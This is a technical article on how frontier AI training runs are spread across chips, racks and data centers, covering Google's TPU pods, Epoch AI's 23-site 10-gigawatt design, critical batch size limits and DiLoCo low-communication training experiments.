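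Google has built large units for much longer. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's pods grew from 256 chips in 2017 to 9,216 in 2025. An Ironwood pod has a peak speed of 42.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to about 21,500 H100s. Software can address all 1.77 petabytes of its chips' memory as one shared space.

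But not all chips in a pod have fast connections to one another. In an NVL72 rack, switches let any GPU send data to any other at full speed. In an Ironwood pod, each chip links directly to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces also connect, and data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Jouppi and colleagues give the pod's bisection bandwidth, the total capacity between its two halves, as 76.8 terabytes per second. If all 4,608 chips in one half sent data across at once, each would have about 17 gigabytes per second, about a third of what Reflection's GPUs had between racks. The grid suits all-reduce operations, which can run between neighbors, better than traffic between arbitrary pairs of chips.

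Google assembles its pods from cubes of 64 chips. Since TPU v4, movable mirrors have directed the light signals between cubes, so software can combine any working cubes into one machine. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes. Four jobs of about 2,000 chips each, a common size at Google, use 128 cubes and leave 16 as spares. The mirrors also let Google use each cube as soon as it is installed. With TPU v3, Google had to install and test all 1,024 chips in a pod before using any of them.

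Other chipmakers sell units between these sizes. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks, with two levels of switches, according to *StrataCL* (2026). Amazon joins 64 Trainium2 chips into one unit, or up to 144 of the newer Trainium3 chips.

### Why mixture-of-experts models and long contexts favor large units

In a mixture-of-experts model, developers usually spread the experts of each layer over many chips. The chip processing a token sends the token's activations to the chips that hold the chosen experts, which send their results back. This happens at every layer, and each chip exchanges data with many others at once.

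Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of link speed on serving DeepSeek-V3 to users. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts (eight chosen ones and one that all tokens share) and consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. The data to move is

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6 million bytes.

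This transfer takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, the speed between DeepSeek's servers, and 6.7 microseconds at the 900 gigabytes per second of an NVL72 rack. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, so each of the model's 61 layers takes twice that long. This limits each user to 67 tokens per second on the slower network and about 1,200 on the faster one. Both are theoretical upper limits that assume computation takes no longer than communication, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the faster network.

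DeepSeek's own service spreads the experts over 32 GPUs to process a user's prompt and over 144, twice as many as an NVL72 rack holds, to generate the answer, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). In training, larger units remove some restrictions that DeepSeek had to work around. Reflection, for example, kept all traffic between Beam's experts inside the rack.

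Long contexts favor large units mainly because of memory. To generate each new token, a model uses stored data about all the earlier ones. Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes per token, so a text of 131,072 tokens needs about 68 gigabytes, most of the 80 gigabytes on an H100. A large unit can split this data across its chips and still reach all of it quickly. Model design can also reduce the memory needed, as in DeepSeek-V3, which compresses the data to 70 kilobytes per token, or about 9 gigabytes for the same text.

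Long contexts have a smaller effect on communication in training. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on sequences of 131,072 tokens, it divided each sequence among 16 servers, and utilization fell only from 41% to 38%. The data exchanged grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the attention calculation, which compares tokens with one another, grows with the square of the length. The chips therefore spend a larger share of their time computing when the text is long. Beam's utilization fell much further, to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000, but part of that drop occurred because Reflection left the attention calculation out of its count of useful work.

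### Runs across several data centers

While chipmakers have been putting more chips into each unit, the largest operators have also been connecting sites to one another. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on TPU v4 pods in multiple data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023). It split the model among the chips within each pod and used data parallelism between pods. Its network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training, in which all the pods combine their gradients at every step. Goodput for the largest job rose from 85% to 97%, largely because each pod held a full copy of the model's current state, so the system could recover from a failure using an intact copy instead of reading the state from storage.

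Google trained Gemini 2.5 in the same way, on several TPU v5p pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. Even two pods would have 17,920 chips, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. It is less clear how far apart the data centers were. Epoch AI describes them as nearby buildings, which would fit the way Google builds. The newsletter article *Data Centers 2026* reports that Google has the top two places in a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which treats linked campuses as single AI supercomputers. One is around Omaha and the other is around Columbus, Ohio. The Columbus group has more than a gigawatt of capacity, about half of it for AI.

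Meta's training on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, described earlier, is another working example. Completed runs are therefore good evidence that synchronous training works between neighboring data centers, but the evidence for long distances is weaker.

In May 2025, NVIDIA tested a much longer link by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. The test shows that chips can exchange gradients for a large model over that distance, but it is weaker evidence of how reliably such a link would work over months of training. NVIDIA also sells the networking equipment involved.

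Microsoft has announced a capability on a similar scale. It is using a dedicated network to connect its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, which are a little over 1,000 km apart in a straight line. The company says the network is for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud service), but it doesn't name a model trained that way in that statement.

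One such site would be enough to repeat the largest known run, Grok 4's. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, it could complete a run as large as Grok 4's in about a month. Linking distant sites will matter for much larger runs, or for owners who can't free a whole site for one job. Epoch AI's design study of a much larger run spreads ten gigawatts across 23 sites. Decoupled DiLoCo, an experimental method, would let sites synchronize less often than Google's did.

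### What developers withhold

Meta published enough detail about Llama 3.1 to reconstruct most of the training run. Google's account of Gemini 2.5, published a year later, gives the chip type, the pod size and precise figures for lost time, but not the number of pods, so outsiders can't use it to calculate the total computing power.

When developers disclose less, researchers rely on indirect signs. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for scores at least as high as those of weaker models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimated the training compute of the models it found. But a good score doesn't reliably indicate the size of a run. DeepSeek-V3 needed only a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, and without DeepSeek's own figures an analyst could easily have overestimated its cluster.

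The lack of disclosure also makes it hard to tell whether training runs are still growing as fast as before. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, some run should have passed 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, but by September none was known to have done so. Epoch AI had projected that around 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, a projection based on models whose compute it could estimate.

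Larger runs may have taken place in secret, or developers may have put their additional chips to other uses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use a great deal of compute for experiments to find the best way to train before committing to a long run. They may have learned the risk of skipping this work from Grok 4. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

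## Calculations of how far apart the chips can be

Few results from long-distance training are public, so the case for it rests mainly on calculations comparing the time sites need to exchange gradients with the time they spend computing between exchanges.

### The time available for each exchange

Data parallelism needs one exchange per training step, and

synchronization time = data sent ÷ bandwidth + latency.

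In the ring pattern described earlier, each participant sends nearly twice as much data per step as the gradient contains. If the links carry traffic around the ring in both directions at once, each direction carries half of that data.

If the chips wait during the exchange, a synchronization time equal to 5% of the computing time makes the run 5% longer. The real loss is usually smaller, because part of the exchange can overlap with computing. The computing time between exchanges follows from the batch size:

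number of steps = training tokens ÷ batch size

computing time per step = length of the run ÷ number of steps.

Larger batches therefore allow longer intervals, but only up to a point. To find where the returns diminish, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of small models with different batch sizes. Their results fit the formula

*D* = *D*min × (1 + *B* ÷ *B*crit),

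where *D* is the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given accuracy with batch size *B*, *D*min is the smallest number that would do, and *B*crit is the critical batch size. At a fifth of the critical batch size, the run needs 20% more data than the minimum. At the critical batch size it needs twice the minimum. At five times the critical batch size it needs six times the minimum, and the number of steps is only 40% lower than at the critical batch size itself.

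Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the size of the model. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) had already found almost the same relationship in models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a different formula and also finds that the number of steps depends mostly on the amount of data. If the batch grows with the square root of the data, so does the number of steps. A run with 100 times as much data needs 10 times as many steps, and if it has to finish in the same time, each step can take only a tenth as long.

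### Training over home internet

Epoch AI applied this reasoning to a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32-bit gradients, on home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or 8.3 days. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. The exchanges alone would take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

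In a 100-day run, each step would have 37 seconds. The exchange would take more than 19,000 times that long, and every participant would need a connection of about 1.2 terabits per second to complete it in time. A latency of a tenth of a second is negligible when the exchange takes about eight days. Sending 16-bit gradients would halve the time, but the exchange would still be far too slow.

The calculation also assumes that each participant can store the whole model, which takes 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even if storage were not a problem, a 60-megabit link could synchronize a model of only about 600 million parameters in ten minutes. Training a large model over such links therefore requires a different method, such as one that synchronizes rarely.

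### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

The same formula gives a very different result for a company with its own fiber. Epoch AI worked out a design for its 10 GW run that uses 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and the listed amounts total 10.03 GW. A data center near each plant would connect to its neighbors in a fiber ring 4,800 km long. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, but uses them to show that enough power exists within such an area.

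The sites would hold about 51,000 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilization, the GPUs could do about 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, enough for the run described earlier, which would train a model with 4 trillion active parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model would have 72 trillion parameters in total, and the sites would have to exchange gradients for all of them.

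Epoch AI extrapolated Bergsma and colleagues' results to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. With 16-bit gradients and a ring that carries traffic both ways, each link must carry 72 trillion × 16 bits, or 1.15 petabits, in each direction. At 6 petabits per second, that takes 192 milliseconds. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and the switches at 23 sites add less than one millisecond. Even at an error rate of one bit in 10¹⁵, each exchange would need about one retransmission, which adds roughly another millisecond.

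The table compares the two examples.

| | Home internet | 23 linked sites |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 72 trillion |
| Bits per gradient entry | 32 | 16 |
| Speed of each link | 60 megabits per second | 6 petabits per second |
| Time per exchange | 8.3 days | 0.22 seconds |
| Steps | 235,000 | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per step in a 100-day run | 37 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

For the linked sites, the exchange takes about 4.5% as long as the computing, so the run would last less than five days longer than at a single site. Distance accounts for very little of the added time. Epoch AI set a limit of 250 milliseconds per exchange, long enough for light to travel through 50,000 km of fiber, which is more than the distance around the Earth.

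Bandwidth is the harder requirement to meet. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and about 100 times that of the 57.6-terabit connection between two data centers described earlier. Over that connection, the exchange would take 20 seconds, four times as long as the computing. But the same connection could carry the 16-bit gradient of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about 0.2 seconds, a small fraction of the 37 seconds of computing in the first example.

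### What the network would cost

Epoch AI's estimate for the network comes from three items.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying fiber underground | 4,800 km × $53,314 | $256 million |
| The fiber itself | 4,800 km × 118 pairs × $57 | $32 million |
| Switches | 23 sites × 236 × $21,599 | $117 million |

These add up to $405 million, and Epoch AI's rounded total is $410 million. The total leaves out amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to cost less than $5 million, and transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals into light and back. Each link would need about 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so the whole ring would need around 345,000 transceivers. The true cost could be several times higher.

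Epoch AI estimates that data centers for the run would cost about $90 billion, at $12 million per megawatt of IT power. The run's 10 GW also includes cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI assumes adds 35% to IT power. Dividing 10 by 1.35 gives 7.4 GW of IT power, which would cost $89 billion. (Epoch AI's own note has 7.7 GW, which seems to be a slip.) The racks would cost another $150 billion. Even if the network cost ten times Epoch AI's estimate, it would be less than 2% of the $240 billion for buildings and racks.

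*GeoPipe* (2025), which describes a system for training across three data centers on Huawei chips, instead calls dedicated high-bandwidth links impractical because they are expensive and make poor use of their capacity. The links in Epoch AI's design would indeed be idle about 96% of the time unless the sites could overlap more of the exchange with computing. Laying 100 km of fiber costs about $5 million at Epoch AI's price, which is trivial for the owner of a gigawatt site but not for a company that rents a few hundred GPUs. Cloud providers' scheduling software typically keeps each training job in a single region to avoid long-distance traffic, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026).

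Distance alone therefore doesn't prevent an owner who can pay for dedicated fiber from spreading the chips out. People with only ordinary internet connections lack the bandwidth to train a model together, even if they live next door to one another, unless they change the training method.

### How reliable the batch size estimate is

The design depends heavily on the batch of 1.1 billion tokens, and the evidence for that number is indirect. One of the larger models in Bergsma and colleagues' experiments had 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI's run would use 20,000 times as much data. DeepSeek-V3 provides a partial check at an intermediate scale. Scaling the 1.1 billion down by the square-root rule gives a batch of about 95 million tokens for a dataset the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and DeepSeek trained successfully with 63 million.

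Other measurements are less encouraging. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model from various points in training. They trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. This limit started near zero, rose quickly, and then leveled off at about 17 million tokens in both models. Merrill and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this pattern fits the square-root rule.

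A batch size of 17 million tokens is unlikely to be a firm ceiling. DeepSeek used batches almost four times as large, and Merrill and colleagues applied a stricter test than Bergsma and colleagues, who define the critical batch size as the point where a run needs twice the minimum data. If the ceiling were firm, Epoch AI's run would need about 119 million steps, each with 73 milliseconds of computing. The exchange would take three times as long as the computing, so the run would last about 400 days. Even with more bandwidth, the 24-millisecond delay would add a third to the computing time.

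That doubling has a drawback that Epoch AI's comparison leaves out. Suppose the 23 sites used a fifth of the critical batch size, or 220 million tokens. Each step would take only 0.95 seconds to compute, so the same exchange would lengthen the run by 23% instead of 4.5%. But the model would need 40% less data to reach the same accuracy. By the formula, the linked sites would finish in about 74 days instead of 105, and a single site with no such exchange would finish in 60. The smaller batch would be faster in either case, but the slowdown from linking the sites would be larger than Epoch AI's figure. Tripling the bandwidth would cut that slowdown to about 9%, for roughly $300 million more at Epoch AI's prices.

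Latency matters more as steps get shorter and links get faster. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study from the fiber manufacturer Corning, reports that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce GPU utilization, because propagation delay becomes a larger share of total communication time as network cards get faster. That share is 11% in Epoch AI's design and would be 27% with triple the bandwidth.

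Better training methods may ease the limit. Merrill and colleagues started with a small batch and doubled it twice as the critical batch size rose, which let them train a 1-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps with slightly better results. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also matters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, still trains well at batch sizes where the widely used AdamW starts to do worse.

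### Limits inside a single cluster

Batch size also limits how large a training run can be when all the chips are in one place. A model's layers have to run in order, and each training step has to wait for the previous one. More chips can shorten each calculation, but not below a certain minimum. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates the largest possible run from these limits.

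In their simplified model, each layer requires two matrix multiplications in sequence on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100 GPU, however small the matrices. Allowing for network delay as well, they assumed 9 microseconds. A model with 100 layers then needs at least

4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

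per step, no matter how many chips work on it. They also assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. A model with *N* parameters then needs 20*N*/*B* steps. For *L* layers, a minimum time *t* per multiplication and a run of length *T*, this gives

*N* ≤ *T* × *B* ÷ (80 × *L* × *t*).

With a batch of 4 million tokens and a three-month run, the limit is about 430 trillion parameters. By the rule from earlier, training a model of that size takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This "latency wall" is about 40,000 times the estimated compute of Grok 4.

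Efficiency would fall well before that point. Multiplying two square matrices of width *d* takes about 2*d*³ operations but only 3*d*² memory reads and writes. As developers spread a model over more chips, each chip gets smaller matrices, and moving the data takes up a growing share of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this for clusters of H100s in servers of eight. In runs of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models, utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Epoch AI's 10 GW run lies between those two thresholds, and Epoch AI assumes that developers have solved the coordination problems within each site.

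The table shows how the first threshold changes under different assumptions. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and in this model's baseline it links only the eight GPUs in a server.

| Assumption, for models that use all their parameters | Run size at which utilization starts to fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 clusters as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
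| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch size grows as DeepSeek found in 2024 | 3 × 10³³ |

The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute, so a run 100 times larger could use batches about twice as large. Zhang and colleagues present their faster growth rate partly as a way around the latency wall. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates that this faster growth would raise the efficiency threshold by a factor of about 100, as the table shows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the DeepSeek figure rather optimistic. They also warn that their results are very sensitive to the assumptions. For example, the latency wall rises with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch size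 quadruples the largest possible run.

Epoch AI separately estimated in 2024 that the latency wall lies between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, assuming larger batches and runs of up to nine months. It expected power and chip supply to limit training first, at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The latency wall is therefore unlikely to matter this decade, but the fall in efficiency could. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. Hardware has since improved, with NVIDIA's newer racks extending NVLink from 8 GPUs to 72.

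The latency formula also shows that tensor parallelism would work badly between distant sites. If each matrix multiplication had to wait for a signal to travel through 1,000 km of fiber, its minimum time would rise from 9 to about 5,000 microseconds, and the largest possible three-month run would shrink to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Why larger models can suit slow links

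In data parallelism, the ratio of computing to communication depends on how many tokens each participant processes between exchanges. A larger model does not improve this ratio, because doubling the parameters doubles both the size of the gradient and the computing per token.

Pipeline parallelism, by contrast, needs less bandwidth relative to computing as a model gets wider. For each token, a group of layers passes on a list of numbers as long as the layer is wide, while the computing grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width gives each machine twice as much to send but four times as much to compute, which halves the bandwidth needed per unit of computing. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) called this the square-cube law of distributed training, after the principle in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface. In its experiments, some of the larger models trained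 at full efficiency on connections of a few hundred megabits per second.

In GPT-3, for example, each layer has about 1.8 billion parameters and a width of 12,288, so each token requires about 11 billion operations per layer and 197 kilobits of data in each direction. A chip that does 20 trillion useful operations per second and holds one layer would need about 360 megabits per second each way. This is consistent with the SWARM results, but it is six times the 60 megabits per second of a home connection. A chip that held six layers would need only 60 megabits per second, but those layers have 11 billion parameters, and training them would take far more memory than home GPUs have.

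Faster chips need faster connections. An H100 that does 400 trillion useful operations per second, as in Llama 3.1's training, would need 7.2 gigabits per second with one layer. The square-cube law therefore helps a network of slower machines more than a network of the newest ones. The law also applies to tensor parallelism in theory, but *SWARM Parallelism* estimates that this method would be practical at 500 megabits per second only for layers more than 65,536 units wide, over five times the width of GPT-3's.

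### One large site or several linked ones

Even where linking sites is technically feasible, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus if they can get one. Every long-distance link adds a point of failure and complicates saving progress, scheduling and synchronization. The company also has to follow several sets of local rules and find skilled workers and materials in each place. Laying fiber across state lines requires many permits, though the fiber may be cheap compared with the data centers.

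A single site is also a safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that linked sites can, and some that they can't. Current trends favor linked sites, since synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning are easier to spread out than pretraining. But a new method that required more communication could make a distributed network much less useful, so companies have continued to plan very large campuses. The developer Crusoe, for example, says its 1.8 GW project in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

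Linked sites make it easier to obtain power. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers without new power plants if the data centers reduced their consumption for about 22 hours a year, but that capacity is spread over many locations. Utilities are also reluctant to invest in supplying one very large customer, because demand for AI could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. Smaller loads in several regions would be easier to replace. Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

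A company can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, but at the time of its study, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. A large load in one place can also destabilize the local grid, especially if its power use fluctuates. A network of linked sites can keep growing after any one location reaches its limit, because the owner can add another data center.

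These constraints could greatly affect how much compute one run can use. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single US campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power, while one company's linked sites could have 2 to 45 GW. Its central estimate for linked sites was 8 GW, based on the assumptions that US data centers would have 30 GW for AI, that the largest company would control a third of this, and that the company could use 80% of its share for one run.

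Epoch AI expects companies to continue normally using a single site for training runs of up to about 1 GW. For runs of more than 10 GW, it expects them to link sites of several hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. The largest sites planned for 2028, with around 2 GW of IT power, could be used alone or as part of such a network.

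## Controlled experiments with infrequent synchronization

Low-communication training avoids most of the exchanges that make long-distance training slow, but the separate copies of the model diverge between merges, which could make the final model worse. Researchers measure this effect by training one model in the usual way and another with infrequent merges, then comparing their errors.

### How DiLoCo works

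Most of this research builds on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication" training. Suppose that *k* groups of chips start with identical copies of a model, whose parameters are *θ*old. Each group takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. Group *i* then has parameters *θ*i, and it calculates its total change over the round:

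Δi = *θ*old − *θ*i.

This list is called a pseudo-gradient, because it has one number per parameter and the training software uses it like a gradient. The groups average their lists, and a second optimizer, the outer optimizer, turns the average into new shared parameters:

Δ = (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + Δk) ÷ *k*

*θ*new = OuterOpt(*θ*old, Δ).

Every group replaces its copy with *θ*new and begins the next round.

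The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from *θ*old, which gives the plain average of the copies. This performed poorly in Douillard and colleagues' tests, and they got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. Changes that go in the same direction over several rounds build up, while changes that keep reversing partly cancel.

A pseudo-gradient is the same size as an ordinary gradient, but the groups send it once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so the total data sent falls by a factor of *H*. For a model like DeepSeek-V3 on home internet connections, *H* = 500 would cut the exchange time from about 5,300 years to 10.6 years, which is still far too long.

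In the main experiment, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model with *H* = 500, starting from a copy already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps. The table gives the resulting perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Method | Compute after the first 24,000 steps | Relative time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
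| DiLoCo, 8 groups | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One group, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo, which trains copies of a model side by side, did better than data parallelism while using the same compute and 500 times less communication. But training a single copy for eight times as many steps did better still.

Merging less often did only mild harm, with perplexity rising by 2.9% when *H* increased from 50 to 1,000. It also made little difference whether the groups trained on similar or different kinds of text.

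### Sending the changes in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. At the end of each round, every group has to send its whole list at once, and its chips wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the method in three ways.

They divided the model into pieces of three layers each and merged the pieces at different times. With two pieces and *H* = 100, for example, the groups would merge one piece at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each piece still trains for 100 steps between merges. A 24-layer model has eight pieces, so peak traffic falls by a factor of eight.

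The chips also keep training while a piece is in transit. When the merged piece arrives, each group blends it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend a limit of five steps because longer delays save little additional time.

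Finally, the groups send each number in four bits, one for the sign and three for the size. They add the numbers in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't accumulate in the sum. Using four-bit values did no measurable harm, unlike leaving some values out.

The full method matched ordinary data parallelism on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on up to 250 billion tokens. Both reached a loss of 2.45. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while the full method exchanged 11, or 400 times less. Merging every 100 steps cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and the shorter numbers cut it by another factor of 4. Over a 1-gigabit link, the run would take 8.75 hours instead of 1,097.

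For larger models, Douillard and colleagues simulated the time spent on computing and communication. With models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, the new method kept the chips busy 95% of the time using links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The simulation counts only bandwidth between data centers, and it can't show how well a 100-billion-parameter model would learn. The main training experiments went up to 4 billion parameters and used only two groups.

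The three changes also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without dividing the model into pieces. With a five-step delay, training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings from the streaming experiments. Merging in pieces seems to keep training stable as well as reducing peak traffic.

### How the loss changes with more copies

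The most systematic evidence on the number of copies comes from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with one, two, four or eight DiLoCo copies, which merged every 30 steps. Both methods used the same number of tokens in every comparison, normally 20 per parameter. The researchers searched for the best batch size and learning rates for each combination, then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which would have been too expensive to tune directly.

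The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data parallelism.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
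| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

(For four copies at 4 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues print +0.18%, but their losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give +0.27%.)

A single copy has no other copies to merge with, but it still benefits from the outer optimizer's momentum. Using more copies raises the loss, but by less as models get larger. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale relative to data parallelism.

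That conclusion is well supported up to 2.4 billion parameters but less so above that. With four copies, the gap stopped shrinking, going from 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters to 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The trend lines fitted to the smaller models imply that four copies should have matched data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters, and eight copies at about 10 billion. Imperfect settings for the two largest models may explain the difference. But the trend lines also missed the actual losses at 10 billion parameters by 3% or more, about ten times the gap between the methods, so they are a poor guide to which method would do better at larger sizes.

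DiLoCo also works well with larger batches than data parallelism does, and the best batch size increases with the number of copies. A larger batch means fewer steps, so DiLoCo could finish sooner even over fast networks.

How much bandwidth the method saves depends on how long the operator will let chips sit idle. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 50% or 95% of the time for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with 20-second steps.

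| Method | Gigabits per second for 50% | Gigabits per second for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 324 | 687 |
| DiLoCo, merging every 10 steps | 49 | 391 |
| DiLoCo, merging every 100 steps | 4.3 | 72 |
| DiLoCo, merging every 300 steps | 1.7 | 28 |

With merges every 100 steps, the required bandwidth falls by a factor of 75 at 50% but by less than 10 at 95%. Ordinary data parallelism can send most of its gradient during the backward pass, whereas chips using the original DiLoCo mostly wait until the exchange is over, a delay that the streaming version removes.

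### The penalty for thousands of copies

An owner who links a few large sites would need only a few copies, while an open network might need thousands. Epoch AI interprets the scaling study to mean that a run with eight copies needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Extrapolating to 10,000 copies gives about six times as much.

The calculation assumes that the penalty is a power of the number of copies. If 8 to some power is 1.5, the power is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 8 = 0.195, and

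10,000^0.195 ≈ 6.

The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo results gives somewhat higher numbers. For a model with *N* parameters and *k* copies, it predicts a loss of

*L* = 19.226 × *N*^−0.0985 × *k*^0.0116.

*N* has to grow by a factor of *k*^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or *k*^0.118, to cancel the effect of more copies. At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of training text grows in proportion to *N*, so compute grows with the square of *N*, or by a factor of *k*^0.236. Training with 8 copies needs 1.6 times as much compute as with one copy, and training with 10,000 needs almost nine times as much.

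The difference between sixfold and ninefold is small compared with the uncertainty in the method. The formula uses one penalty for models of every size, although the measured penalty shrank as models grew. Applying the same conversion to the losses at individual sizes gives an eight-copy penalty of 2.2-fold at 35 million parameters and 1.34-fold at 2.4 billion. Extrapolated to 10,000 copies, these penalties become 34-fold and 3.7-fold.

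Even that range assumes the power law holds for 1,250 times as many copies as the study tested. Charles and colleagues tried four types of formula, and a simple power law was the least accurate at predicting the losses of their 2.4-billion-parameter models. In the most accurate one, the benefit of a larger model depends on the number of copies. With thousands of copies, that formula would predict that larger models do worse than smaller ones, so it can't be extrapolated that far.

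Batch size is another reason for doubt. By the study's fit, the best total batch grows as *k*^0.34. Going from one copy to 10,000 would multiply the total batch by only 23, so each copy would get about 1/440 as much text per step as a single copy training alone. Nobody knows whether batches this small would produce useful pseudo-gradients.

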